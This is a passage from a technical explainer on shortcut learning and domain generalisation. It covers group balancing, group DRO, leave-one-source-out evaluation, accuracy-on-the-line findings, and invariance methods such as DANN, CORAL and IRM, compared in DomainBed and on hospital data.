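| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best average only because of MNLI. On the other three datasets, the differences between it and the two methods that balance groups are no larger than the variation between runs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MNLI, where only 7 per cent of training examples contain one of the negation words. Subsampling discards 96 per cent of that dataset to remove a shortcut that applies to few examples.

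Ordinary training also did far better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, where its best worst-group accuracy was 47.8 per cent on CelebA and 63.7 per cent on Waterbirds, probably because the search for good settings was wider. So much of group DRO's original advantage on these two datasets may have come from a poorly tuned baseline.

On Waterbirds, subsampling did at least as well as balanced weights, even though it keeps only 224 of 4,795 images and the weights would give an effective sample size of about 650. Effective sample size measures how precisely the weighted data estimate a fixed model's loss, not what a network will learn from them. The networks had also been pretrained on much larger collections, and Idrissi and colleagues wonder whether the benchmarks are too easy.

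Their other results fit the explanation about networks that memorise. With only weak regularisation and no early stopping, subsampling groups lost 1.5 points on average, group DRO lost 10.3 and balanced draws lost 12. Balanced draws with early stopping are partly a form of subsampling. In the two-source example, 2,000 balanced draws with replacement would include about 92 per cent of the rare items but only 46 per cent of the common ones.

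Group labels mattered most for choosing between trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, results fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Just Train Twice, which doesn't use group labels in training, lost 19.7 points, so it still needs them for choosing settings.

### The choice of groups

All these methods depend on how one defines the groups. In the two-source example, each source makes up half the data, and so does each label. Balancing by source or label alone would therefore give every item a weight of 1 and change nothing. Only groups defined by both source and label separate the items that fit the shortcut from those that contradict it.

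Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested how much this matters. They were following up a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Balancing the sexes had not helped, and the cause turned out to be chest drains and wires, which were linked to disease to different degrees in men and women. Their own experiments covered handwritten digits, chest X-rays, CelebA and CivilComments. Each dataset had a label Y, a shortcut attribute A and a second attribute S that split the data in half. A agreed with Y in 87.5 per cent of training examples overall, with 95 per cent agreement in one half and 80 per cent in the other. In the X-rays, A was a pacemaker and S was the patient's sex. Y, A and S were independent in the test data.

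Compared with ordinary training, resampling and group DRO raised the AUC by more than 0.07 in some cases when groups were based on A and Y, but lowered it by up to 0.08 with other groupings. Grouping by S made results worse in 10 of 16 experiments, which included two other methods. It also failed to help the worse-off half of S. Averaged over resampling and group DRO, that half's accuracy was 69.4 per cent with groups based on S and 77.9 per cent with groups based on A and Y, compared with 70.5 per cent with ordinary training. A developer who sees poor results for women and balances the data by sex may therefore make the results worse if the model's real shortcut is a pacemaker.

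Alloula and colleagues explain this by how close each grouping can bring the training data to the test distribution. The eight combinations of Y, A and S each have a probability of u = 1/8 in the test data and p in the weighted training data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ u ln(u/p),

is zero when the two distributions are the same. It starts at 0.527, and no weighting of groups based on S, or on S and Y, can reduce it. Groups based on A and Y reduce it to 0.113, and groups based on all three reduce it to zero. The divergence a grouping could reach correlated strongly with the AUC (0.73 to 0.97 across datasets and methods).

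The calculation requires knowing the test distribution and the cause of the problem, which developers rarely do. But the experiments suggest that a rough idea of the cause is enough. Splitting the right groups further made little difference, and assigning up to 10 per cent of examples to the wrong group did little harm.

In Tan and colleagues' comparison of training methods, subsampling did best, with an average worst-group accuracy of 0.65. Repeating examples from the rare groups reached 0.64, while Just Train Twice reached 0.58 and group DRO 0.57, no better than ordinary training. But their version of group DRO defined groups by source alone. The source shortcut is wrong equally often in both sources in their training data, so there is no reason to give either source more weight. The low score is therefore not evidence against group DRO with groups defined by both source and label.

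Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison on three datasets in which the correlated attribute was the patient's sex, the genre of a text or a mention of race. The advantage of balancing was larger, with worst-group accuracy averaging 0.38 with ordinary training, 0.56 with repeated examples and 0.62 with subsampling. LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, reached 0.60, but Tan and colleagues cite work suggesting that its benefit may come from balancing the data. All the experiments used BERT, so they don't show how much balancing would help a recent language model.

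Balancing the training data mostly stopped the models from favouring one source over the other, but it did not make them better at ranking notes from a single hospital. When Tan and colleagues pooled the test examples from both source datasets, subsampling raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.69 to 0.76. When they computed the area within each source and took the mean, it was 0.74 with ordinary training and 0.73 with subsampling.

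## Testing on sources the model has not seen

Most of the balancing experiments tested models on new examples from their training sources, so they can't show how a model would perform at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. To estimate this without waiting for a new hospital, developers can leave one of the existing sources out of training and test the model on it.

### Leave-one-source-out testing

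With S sources, the procedure is:

1. Set aside every example from source k.
2. Train a model on the other S − 1 sources, choosing its settings with validation examples from those sources only.
3. Test the model on source k and record its score.
4. Start again with the next source, until each has had its turn.

Ordinary cross-validation also trains and tests repeatedly, but it pools the examples from all sources and divides them at random into, say, ten parts. Each part then contains examples from every source, and the model trains on about nine tenths of each source before each test. A rule that recognises the source therefore works as well in the test as in training.

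Suppose 80 per cent of scans from hospitals A and B are positive, compared with 20 per cent from C and D, and a model learns only to tell the hospitals apart. Its accuracy in cross-validation is 80 per cent. If the developer holds out D and its scans look like A's, the model labels them all positive and gets 20 per cent right. If they look like C's, it labels them all negative and gets 80 per cent right. Leave-one-source-out testing therefore exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the held-out source.

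Datasets with a common origin, such as two sets of prompts from the same forum, should count as one source. Otherwise the model is trained on one and tested on near-copies from the other. The procedure never tests the model a developer would release, which is trained on all S sources and may do slightly better.

The number of sources limits how precisely the average score can be estimated. A model that scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.62 on five held-out sources has an average of 0.79. If the five are a random sample of all possible sources, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.94, and adding a million examples to each source would hardly narrow it. Real collections are rarely a random sample, because people merge the datasets they can get.

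### Pooled, average and worst-source scores

The way a developer summarises each model's scores across sources can change the models' ranking. In the following example, source 1 has 8,000 examples and the other two have 1,000 each. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Pooled | Average of sources | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 60 | 70 | **89.0** | 75.0 | 60 |
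| Y | 85 | 90 | 62 | 83.2 | **79.0** | 62 |
| Z | 75 | 75 | 74 | 74.9 | 74.7 | **74** |

The pooled score counts every example equally, so it mostly reflects source 1. It is the right choice if future data will come from the same mixture of sources. For a source the model has not seen, the sizes of the old datasets are irrelevant, so the average over sources makes more sense. The worst-source score suits cases where failure on any source is serious, but it is noisy because a small source can score lowest by chance.

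Pooling also causes a problem for the AUC, because it adds comparisons between a positive from one source and a negative from another. In the earlier two-source example, with prevalences of 80 and 20 per cent, a score based only on the source has an AUC of 0.5 within each source and 0.8 on the pooled data. In leave-one-source-out testing, each source's scores also come from a different model, and a score of 0.7 from one model may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. It is safer to compute the AUC within each source and then average.

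### Rebuilt test sets

A model's score can fall on a new source even when researchers tried to make that source match the old one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. They took new images from the same places as the originals, which for ImageNet meant Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period. They also repeated the original labelling process, in which workers saw a class name and a grid of 48 images, and selected the images that belonged to the class. For each class, Recht and colleagues chose ten new images whose selection frequencies, the share of workers who selected each image, were similar to those of the original images.

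Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on a new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on a new CIFAR-10 test set. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. The new ImageNet test set has 10,000 images, so chance could account for only about one point of that drop.

A difference between the old and new images is a more likely cause of the drop in accuracy than overfitting to the test set, even though researchers had tuned models on the same test images for almost a decade. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. But each additional point on the original test set went with 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of models hardly changed. These results don't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

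The selection of images affected accuracy. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the ImageNet test set from the same candidates. The versions had average selection frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93, and accuracy changed by an average of −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points respectively, compared with the original test set. All three contained correctly labelled photographs from Flickr.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the matching itself made the main version too hard. About ten workers judged each image, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. If 60 per cent of all workers would select an image, there is a 17 per cent chance that at least eight out of ten will select it. The candidates from Flickr probably included many such images, whereas the original ImageNet images had already passed a filter. A new image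 with a measured frequency of 0.8 was therefore more likely than an old image with the same measurement to have a true frequency below 0.8.

In their simplified model, the true frequencies follow beta distributions, with parameters (α, β) for the candidates and (α + 1, β) for ImageNet. If n workers judge each image, the frequencies in the rebuilt set follow the mixture

[n / (n + α + β)] × ImageNet + [(α + β) / (n + α + β)] × candidates.

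With n = 10 and α = β = 2, 29 per cent of the mixture comes from the unfiltered candidates. Adding workers reduces that share, but no finite number of workers brings it to zero.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the original images and 80.7 per cent for the new ones, although earlier measurements had given the new images a slightly higher average. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, plus or minus 1.5 points. So about 70 per cent of the drop came from the new images being harder to recognise than intended.

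A low score on any held-out source may mean that the model learned a shortcut, or only that the new source has harder examples. A useful check is to train another model on part of the held-out source and test it on the rest, much as Torralba and Efros did with their car detectors. If that model also does badly, the examples are probably hard.

### Accuracy on the line

The ranking of models often stays stable when they are tested on data from a new source. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's in-distribution accuracy against its out-of-distribution accuracy. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line.

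The line appears most clearly on a probit scale. This replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(a_out) = u Φ⁻¹(a_in) + v.

Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show why the scale used to measure a drop in accuracy matters. The best model's accuracy fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent and an older model's from 85.6 to 73.1. The older model lost about four times as many percentage points, but both fell by 0.45 on the probit scale. The better model was no more robust on that scale; it lost fewer percentage points because the same probit drop is a smaller change in accuracy when accuracy is close to 100 per cent.

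Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce such a line. Each image has a difficulty d, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and a model with skill s classifies it correctly with probability Φ(s − d). Averaging over the images gives

Φ⁻¹(a) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

This is linear in s for any test set, so the accuracies on two test sets are linear in each other. If the new test set is harder but has the same spread of difficulty, then u = 1 and every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount, roughly as on CIFAR-10. The model assumes that the same images are difficult for all classifiers. A shortcut breaks that assumption, because an image that contradicts the shortcut is hard only for the classifiers that use it.

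Miller and colleagues found that the line explained over 99 per cent of the variance (R²) for CIFAR-10 models tested on four other collections of similar objects, and 98 per cent for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The fit was weaker for animal photographs from new camera locations, with an R² of 0.88 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for those trained from scratch. Each group had its own line.

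The linear relationship did not hold on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose test images come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 per cent at the new one. The relationship also did not hold when Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10's images, or for a different split of the camera data.

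When the line holds, developers can choose between models by in-distribution accuracy and need held-out sources only to estimate how far scores will fall. This is often nearly the case for question answering. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared over 350 models on 16 datasets and found that in many cases in-distribution performance alone determined out-of-distribution performance. But in-distribution accuracy was of little use for choosing a model on Camelyon17, which is the closest of these cases to using a model at a new hospital.

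### When better models do worse on new sources

Accuracy on a new source can also fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) took ten networks pretrained for Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did better on the training hospitals did worse at the new one. The pattern disappeared when the researchers plotted all ten networks together after the same number of passes, because the networks differed so much. The researchers suggest that earlier studies missed inverse correlations by sampling models this way. They also found inverse correlations in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, where the test data reverse the link between bird and background by design.

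Wrong labels can have the same effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, used handwritten digits labelled as below five or not. They flipped some of the labels, then gave each digit a colour that partly predicted the resulting label. They trained networks to fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and tested them on digits whose labels were correct and less strongly linked to colour. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were.

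They found the same in over 400 networks trained on satellite images in which the region predicted the label. With a label noise rate of 0.5, the correlation was inverse for networks that fitted every label, but positive for those whose training stopped early or that were too small or too strongly regularised to fit them all. It was also positive for networks trained on clean labels, even though the region still predicted the label.

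To fit a wrong label, a network has to use features unrelated to the task, such as some accidental detail of that image. Sanyal and colleagues call these nuisance features and analyse them for a linear classifier. Suppose it uses k of them, with weights between w_min and w_max in size. A shift moves these features against their weights by γ on average, with a spread of σ, and C is the highest score the classifier gives to any example. If C is at most k w_min γ, the chance that the shift turns a correctly classified positive into an error is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

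Γ = k (w_min γ − C/k)² / (2σ² w_max²).

With all weights equal to 1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 5, the chance is at least 46 per cent for 20 nuisance features and over 99.9 per cent for 100. More training data can make this worse, even while in-distribution accuracy improves. At a fixed error rate, a larger dataset has more wrong labels to memorise, so the classifier uses more nuisance features. The result identifies a risk but does not show how common it is, because a noise rate of 0.5 is far above that of most datasets and the experiments also needed a spurious feature.

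### Benchmarks that may not test for shortcuts

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy often have higher accuracy on data from other sources too, which is odd if shortcuts are as common as the earlier evidence suggests. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern comes from the benchmarks, because the shortcuts still work on the benchmarks' test sources.

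A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a genuine sign is right for 75 per cent of items everywhere, and a shortcut is right for 80 per cent of items in the training sources and q per cent in a new one. Each model follows the shortcut on a random share λ of items and the sign on the rest, so its accuracies in per cent are

a_in = 75 + 5λ and a_out = 75 + (q − 75)λ.

Eliminating λ gives a straight line with a slope of (q − 75)/5. If q is 78, the slope is 0.6, and the models that do best on the new source are those that use the shortcut most. The line can therefore rise even when models rely heavily on a shortcut. The slope is negative only if q is below 75; at q = 20, for example, it is −11.

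Salaudeen and colleagues derive general conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still showed accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the checks covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections of benchmarks. *Spawrious* (2023) had made a related criticism of the satellite data from WILDS. Labels in that data are distributed differently in Africa than elsewhere, but the test images differ mainly in being several years newer and do not reverse the link between region and label.

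This is a good reason not to treat success on such a benchmark as evidence that a training method removes shortcuts. The score is still a fair estimate of performance on future sources that resemble the test source, because the shortcut will keep working there. But it may not predict performance on a source where the correlation has changed.

Even when out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy overall, it can fall on a large group of examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups with an algorithm that uses a table of which test examples each model classifies correctly. It selects a fixed number of examples to minimise the correlation between accuracy on them and in-distribution accuracy. The researchers then checked the correlation on models not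 used in the selection.

One test used chest X-ray models trained on four datasets and tested on a fifth, MIMIC. Across models, in-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 with accuracy on a selected 55,000 of them. The largest group of test examples with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of the test set for toxic comments, a quarter for animal photographs and 6 per cent for PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons classify sketches.

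An algorithm that searches for negative correlations will tend to find some, but random selections of the same size had strongly positive correlations, and the most frequently misclassified examples had weak ones. Wrong test labels might explain the negative correlations in some of the smaller groups, since a better model's predictions match wrong labels less often, but they are a less plausible explanation for 77 per cent of a dataset. A correlation also does not measure how much accuracy is lost. If each extra point of in-distribution accuracy lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on 77 per cent of the images and raised it by one point on the other 23 per cent, overall accuracy would still rise by 0.15 points.

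### Held-out sources that share a shortcut

Some shortcuts work in almost every source. Stanford HAI's article describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs that had learned to detect chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The patients who most need the model don't have a tube yet. Doctors at other hospitals also insert tubes after the diagnosis, so testing the model on a hospital left out of training would probably not reveal the problem.

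In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied question-answering models, which have to find the answer in a passage of text. They ranked popular models trained on the SQuAD dataset, along with some of their own, by accuracy on five other datasets. They also ranked the models by how little each relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those a shortcut can solve and those it can't, and computed the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

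The table compares the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. Where the paper gives two values, the table shows both. The last column shows the average relative drop, in per cent, for a RoBERTa-Large model trained on the given dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement with shortcut ranking (τ) | Reliance on shortcuts after training on it |
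|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 / 0.87 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 / 0.78 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

Accuracy on SearchQA or NaturalQuestions predicted shortcut use less well than accuracy on an in-distribution test. A τ of 0.09 means that the rankings agree on about 55 per cent of pairs, little better than chance. The top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could rely on shortcuts 23 per cent more than the most robust model.

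The last column is evidence that the datasets share shortcuts, because models trained on the other datasets also did worse on SQuAD's questions when SQuAD's shortcuts failed. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on TriviaQA relied heavily on shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was the best dataset for detecting such reliance. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are poor tests because results on them may mostly reflect whether a model can cope with their unusual formats.

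Shared shortcuts also make it harder to tell whether a training method has removed them. Mikula et al. (2024) found in *Think Twice* that methods designed to reduce bias in question answering improved out-of-distribution scores, but that lower reliance on the biased features did not explain the gains. Dividing the questions as Štefánik and colleagues did is a more direct test, but it works only for shortcuts already identified.

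### Held-out sources in the pretraining data

A developer can hold a source out of fine-tuning without knowing whether it was in the pretraining data. The CINIC-10 test set in Miller and colleagues' study, for example, consists of images from ImageNet. It is a new source for a network trained only on CIFAR-10, but a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on the same images, with labels.

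If pretraining included a source's inputs without their labels, a test on that source measures something closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalisation. If pretraining also included the labels, the model may simply remember them. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from a later software release, which shows that memory can help a model pass a test. But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little consistent difference between inference items whose premises appeared in OLMo's training data and other items. Finding a source in the pretraining data is therefore a reason to doubt a score, but it does not prove that the score is too high.

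Outsiders usually can't search the training data of commercial models, but they can write new test items after the model's training has ended, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did, or use records that were never public. The model can't have memorised the answers to new items, but if the people writing them follow the same habits as earlier writers, the old shortcuts will still work.

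## Training methods that seek features shared by all sources

Balancing the training data can remove a shortcut that testing on a held-out source can only expose, but the developer must know which attribute to balance. For another family of methods, the developer needs to know only which source each example came from. These methods compare the sources during training and penalise the network for using features that differ between them, in the hope that the remaining features will also work in a new source.

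Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz divide a network f into a featuriser φ, which turns an input into a list of features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction, so that f(x) = w(φ(x)). Most of the methods then minimise

R(f) + λ × penalty,

where R(f) is the average loss on the pooled training data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, this is ERM. The methods differ in the penalty, and so in what they assume stays the same from source to source.

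### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), which Ganin and co-authors published in 2016, add a second classifier d that predicts an example's source from its features. If R_source is the loss of that classifier, the objective is

min over φ and w, max over d: R(w∘φ) − λ R_source(d∘φ).

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples from every source and compute their features.
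2. Adjust d so that it predicts the source better.
3. Adjust w so that it predicts the label better.
4. Adjust φ so that w does better and d does worse.

In practice, one backward pass through the network computes all the updates. A "gradient reversal layer" flips the sign of the gradient that passes from d back to φ. If training succeeds, the features have the same distribution in every source, and d can identify the source no better than chance.

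DANN therefore assumes that some features have the same distribution in every source and still predict the label well. This assumption fails when prevalence differs between sources. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of source A's items are positive and 20 per cent of source B's. If the features have the same distribution in both sources, any classifier that uses only those features labels the same share q of items positive in each. Its error rate is at least |0.8 − q| in A and |q − 0.2| in B, which averages at least 30 per cent. Features that identify every positive correctly would have different distributions in the two sources, because the values that indicate a positive would be more common in A. A variant called C-DANN avoids the problem by matching the feature distributions separately within each label.

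### Matching means and covariances

CORAL, from a 2016 paper by Sun and Saenko, needs no second classifier. For each batch, it computes the mean μ of the features in each source and their covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The penalty adds up the squared differences over all pairs of sources i and j:

Σ ( ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖² )

Training then adjusts the whole network to reduce the label loss plus λ times this sum.

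CORAL is easier to optimise than a contest between two networks, but it imposes a weaker condition. A feature that is always +1 or −1, with equal probability, has the same mean and variance as one that follows a standard normal distribution, so CORAL would treat the two distributions as matched. CORAL also has DANN's problem with prevalence. A perfect feature, equal to 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, has a mean of 0.8 in source A and 0.2 in source B, and CORAL penalises this difference.

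### Colored MNIST and invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and co-authors proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019, along with Colored MNIST, a test that became the standard illustration of the problem. It consists of handwritten digits coloured red or green, and the task is to tell low digits from high ones. According to *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a random 25 per cent of the labels are flipped, so the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75 per cent of the time. Colour matches the label for 90 per cent of images in one source, 80 per cent in another and only 10 per cent in the third, where the link is reversed.

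Suppose a network trains on the first two sources. Colour predicts the label correctly for 85 per cent of the pooled images and shape for 75 per cent, so the most accurate classifier follows colour whenever the two disagree. On the third source, this classifier is right 10 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The table gives the same calculation for each choice of held-out source, in per cent.

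| Colour matches label in held-out source | Average match in the two training sources | Most accurate rule in training | Accuracy on held-out source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45 | shape | 75 |
| 80 | 50 | shape | 75 |
| 10 | 85 | colour | 10 |

The average of the last column is 53.3 per cent. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, ERM averaged 52.0.

DANN and CORAL have little reason to remove colour here. The two labels are about equally common, so about half the images are red in every source and colour alone does not reveal where an image came from. What differs is the relation between colour and label, and IRM compares the sources on that. It looks for features for which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training source e:

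minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ), where w also minimises Rₑ(w′∘φ) over all classifiers w′, for every e.

Solving this exactly would mean finding the best classifier for each source again after every change to φ. The practical version multiplies the network's output by a number s, fixed at 1, and checks whether changing s would help any source:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ (∂Rₑ(s·f)/∂s at s = 1)² ]

Each training step computes every source's loss and its derivative with respect to s, then adjusts the network to reduce the total. A nonzero derivative means the classifier is overconfident or underconfident for that source.

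In Colored MNIST, a colour rule fitted to the pooled data is 85 per cent confident, which is too low for the first source and too high for the second. The derivatives are −0.087 and +0.087, so the penalty adds 0.0075λ to the objective for each source. A shape rule that is 75 per cent confident has the right confidence for both sources and therefore has no penalty. Its logarithmic loss is higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.42, so its total is lower only if λ is above about 19. The shape rule's advantage also depends on the sources differing, because if colour matched the label for 85 per cent of images in both, the colour rule would have no penalty and IRM would keep it.

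IRM assumes that P(y ∣ φ(x)) is the same in all sources, including the new one. A perfect feature meets this condition at any prevalence, which is an improvement on DANN and CORAL, but an imperfect feature usually fails it when prevalence differs between sources. In the example with sources A and B, a genuine sign that is right for 75 per cent of items implies a 92 per cent chance of a positive label in A but only 43 per cent in B, so IRM would penalise a classifier for using it unless the developer balanced the data first.

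### DomainBed and the choice of settings

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of such methods but tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare them under equal conditions. Its first version has nine algorithms and seven image datasets. The datasets are Colored MNIST, rotated digits (Rotated MNIST), wildlife photographs from different camera locations (Terra Incognita), and four sets of everyday objects whose sources are different photograph collections or styles of picture (VLCS, PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet).

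They held out each source in turn and tried 20 random combinations of settings for every algorithm. Repeating the whole study three times took 45,900 trained networks. They chose between settings in three ways:

- by accuracy on validation examples from the training sources;
- by leave-one-source-out testing among the training sources, followed by retraining on all of them;
- by accuracy on validation examples from the test source, which they call an oracle because a real developer would not have those examples.

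The table gives accuracy in per cent. Besides the methods above, it includes MMD, which matches feature distributions using a more general measure than CORAL does; Mixup, which trains on blends of examples from different sources; and MLDG, which simulates the move to a new source during training. Group DRO treats each source as a group here.

| Method | Average, training sources | Average, leave-one-source-out | Average, oracle | Colored MNIST, training sources | Colored MNIST, oracle |
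|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 | 51.9 | 58.4 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 63.4 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 | 51.6 | 58.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 62.0 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |

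No method beat ERM's average by as much as one point, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list them. They attribute this to a larger network, data augmentation (random changes to training images, such as crops and shifts in colour) and careful tuning, and add that other methods might benefit from these too.

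IRM worked on Colored MNIST with oracle selection, scoring 70.2 per cent out of a possible 75. DANN and CORAL did no better than ERM there, which is expected if colour does not reveal the source, though MMD's score of 63.4 per cent fits that explanation less well. Without the oracle, IRM's advantage disappeared. When the reversed source is held out, colour predicts the label well in all the validation data too, so validation tends to select networks that use colour and does not help a developer find a good value of λ.

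Li, Wu and colleagues tried to solve this by balancing the validation data as well as the training data. They first train a network to predict an image's source from its label and a set of learned features. Those features should capture any attribute whose link to the label changes, in this case colour. They then pair each image with one that has similar features but the opposite label, such as a red image labelled 1 with a red image labelled 0. Ordinary training on these pairs averaged 71.2 per cent on Colored MNIST and reached 69.7 per cent when the reversed source was held out. They used no test data to choose settings. The improvement comes from a form of balancing, which also did best in Tan and colleagues' comparison.

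### Improving ordinary training further

Ordinary training can do much better than DomainBed's ERM. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) improves on it without using the source labels to match features. It trains until validation accuracy stops improving, then retrains on the training and validation data together. It also starts from better pretrained weights, fits the new final layer before adjusting the rest of the network, and averages the network's parameters over the course of training.

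On five of DomainBed's datasets, ERM++ averaged 68.9 per cent, compared with earlier results of 64.2 for ERM, 64.5 for CORAL and 62.6 for DANN, all using ResNet-50. The comparison favours ERM++ because CORAL and DANN did not have its better starting weights or longer training. In earlier research that added a form of parameter averaging, CORAL scored 67.3 and ERM 66.9. CORAL may therefore still add a few tenths of a point, but improvements to ordinary training add much more.

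There is also a theoretical reason why ERM is hard to beat. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, assume that the training sources and any future source are random draws from one population of sources. With n training sources of m examples each and a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss on a new source is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, no more than

training loss + 2𝓡ₘₙ + 2𝓡ₙ + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2mn ) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

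The terms 𝓡ₘₙ and 𝓡ₙ are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well the available models could fit random noise. 𝓡ₙ and the last term depend only on the number of sources. With δ = 0.05 and four sources, the last term is 2.04, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 1,660 sources, however many examples each contained.

The bound is more useful as a guide to what a competing method must achieve. ERM's expected disadvantage against the best available model shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(mn) plus 1/√n. Li, Gouk and Hospedales argue that a better method must either shrink it faster or make a specific assumption about how the data arise. IRM makes such an assumption, so its guarantee depends on how well that assumption holds. The bound also applies only to the average across sources, so ERM may still perform badly on a rare source in which a correlation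 reverses.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales conclude that, because a model can overfit to its sources as well as to its examples, developers should regularise more strongly than usual and choose the strength by leave-one-source-out testing. This conflicts with DomainBed's results, in which choosing settings that way did worse than validation on the training sources. ERM lost 3.2 points, but about 2.5 of them came from Colored MNIST, which has only two training sources, with very different links between colour and label. Li, Gouk and Hospedales also point out that DomainBed's 20 random settings are too few to control a deep network's complexity precisely. Their own tests used linear models on fixed features, whose complexity they could control precisely, and the results favoured choosing by held-out source.

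### Tests on hospital data

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared ERM with seven other methods, including IRM, CORAL and group DRO, on chest X-rays and intensive care records. To predict pneumonia, they trained networks on two American X-ray datasets and tested them on PadChest, a Spanish one. ERM had an AUC of 0.72 and CORAL 0.76, but ERM's results varied by about 0.05 between runs. A network trained on PadChest itself reached 0.84. When the networks predicted eight findings at once, no method beat ERM.

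The intensive care task was to predict deaths in hospital, with the American South as the held-out source. ERM did as well there as a model trained on Southern patients, so there was little shift to correct. Stronger invariance penalties made the predictions worse.

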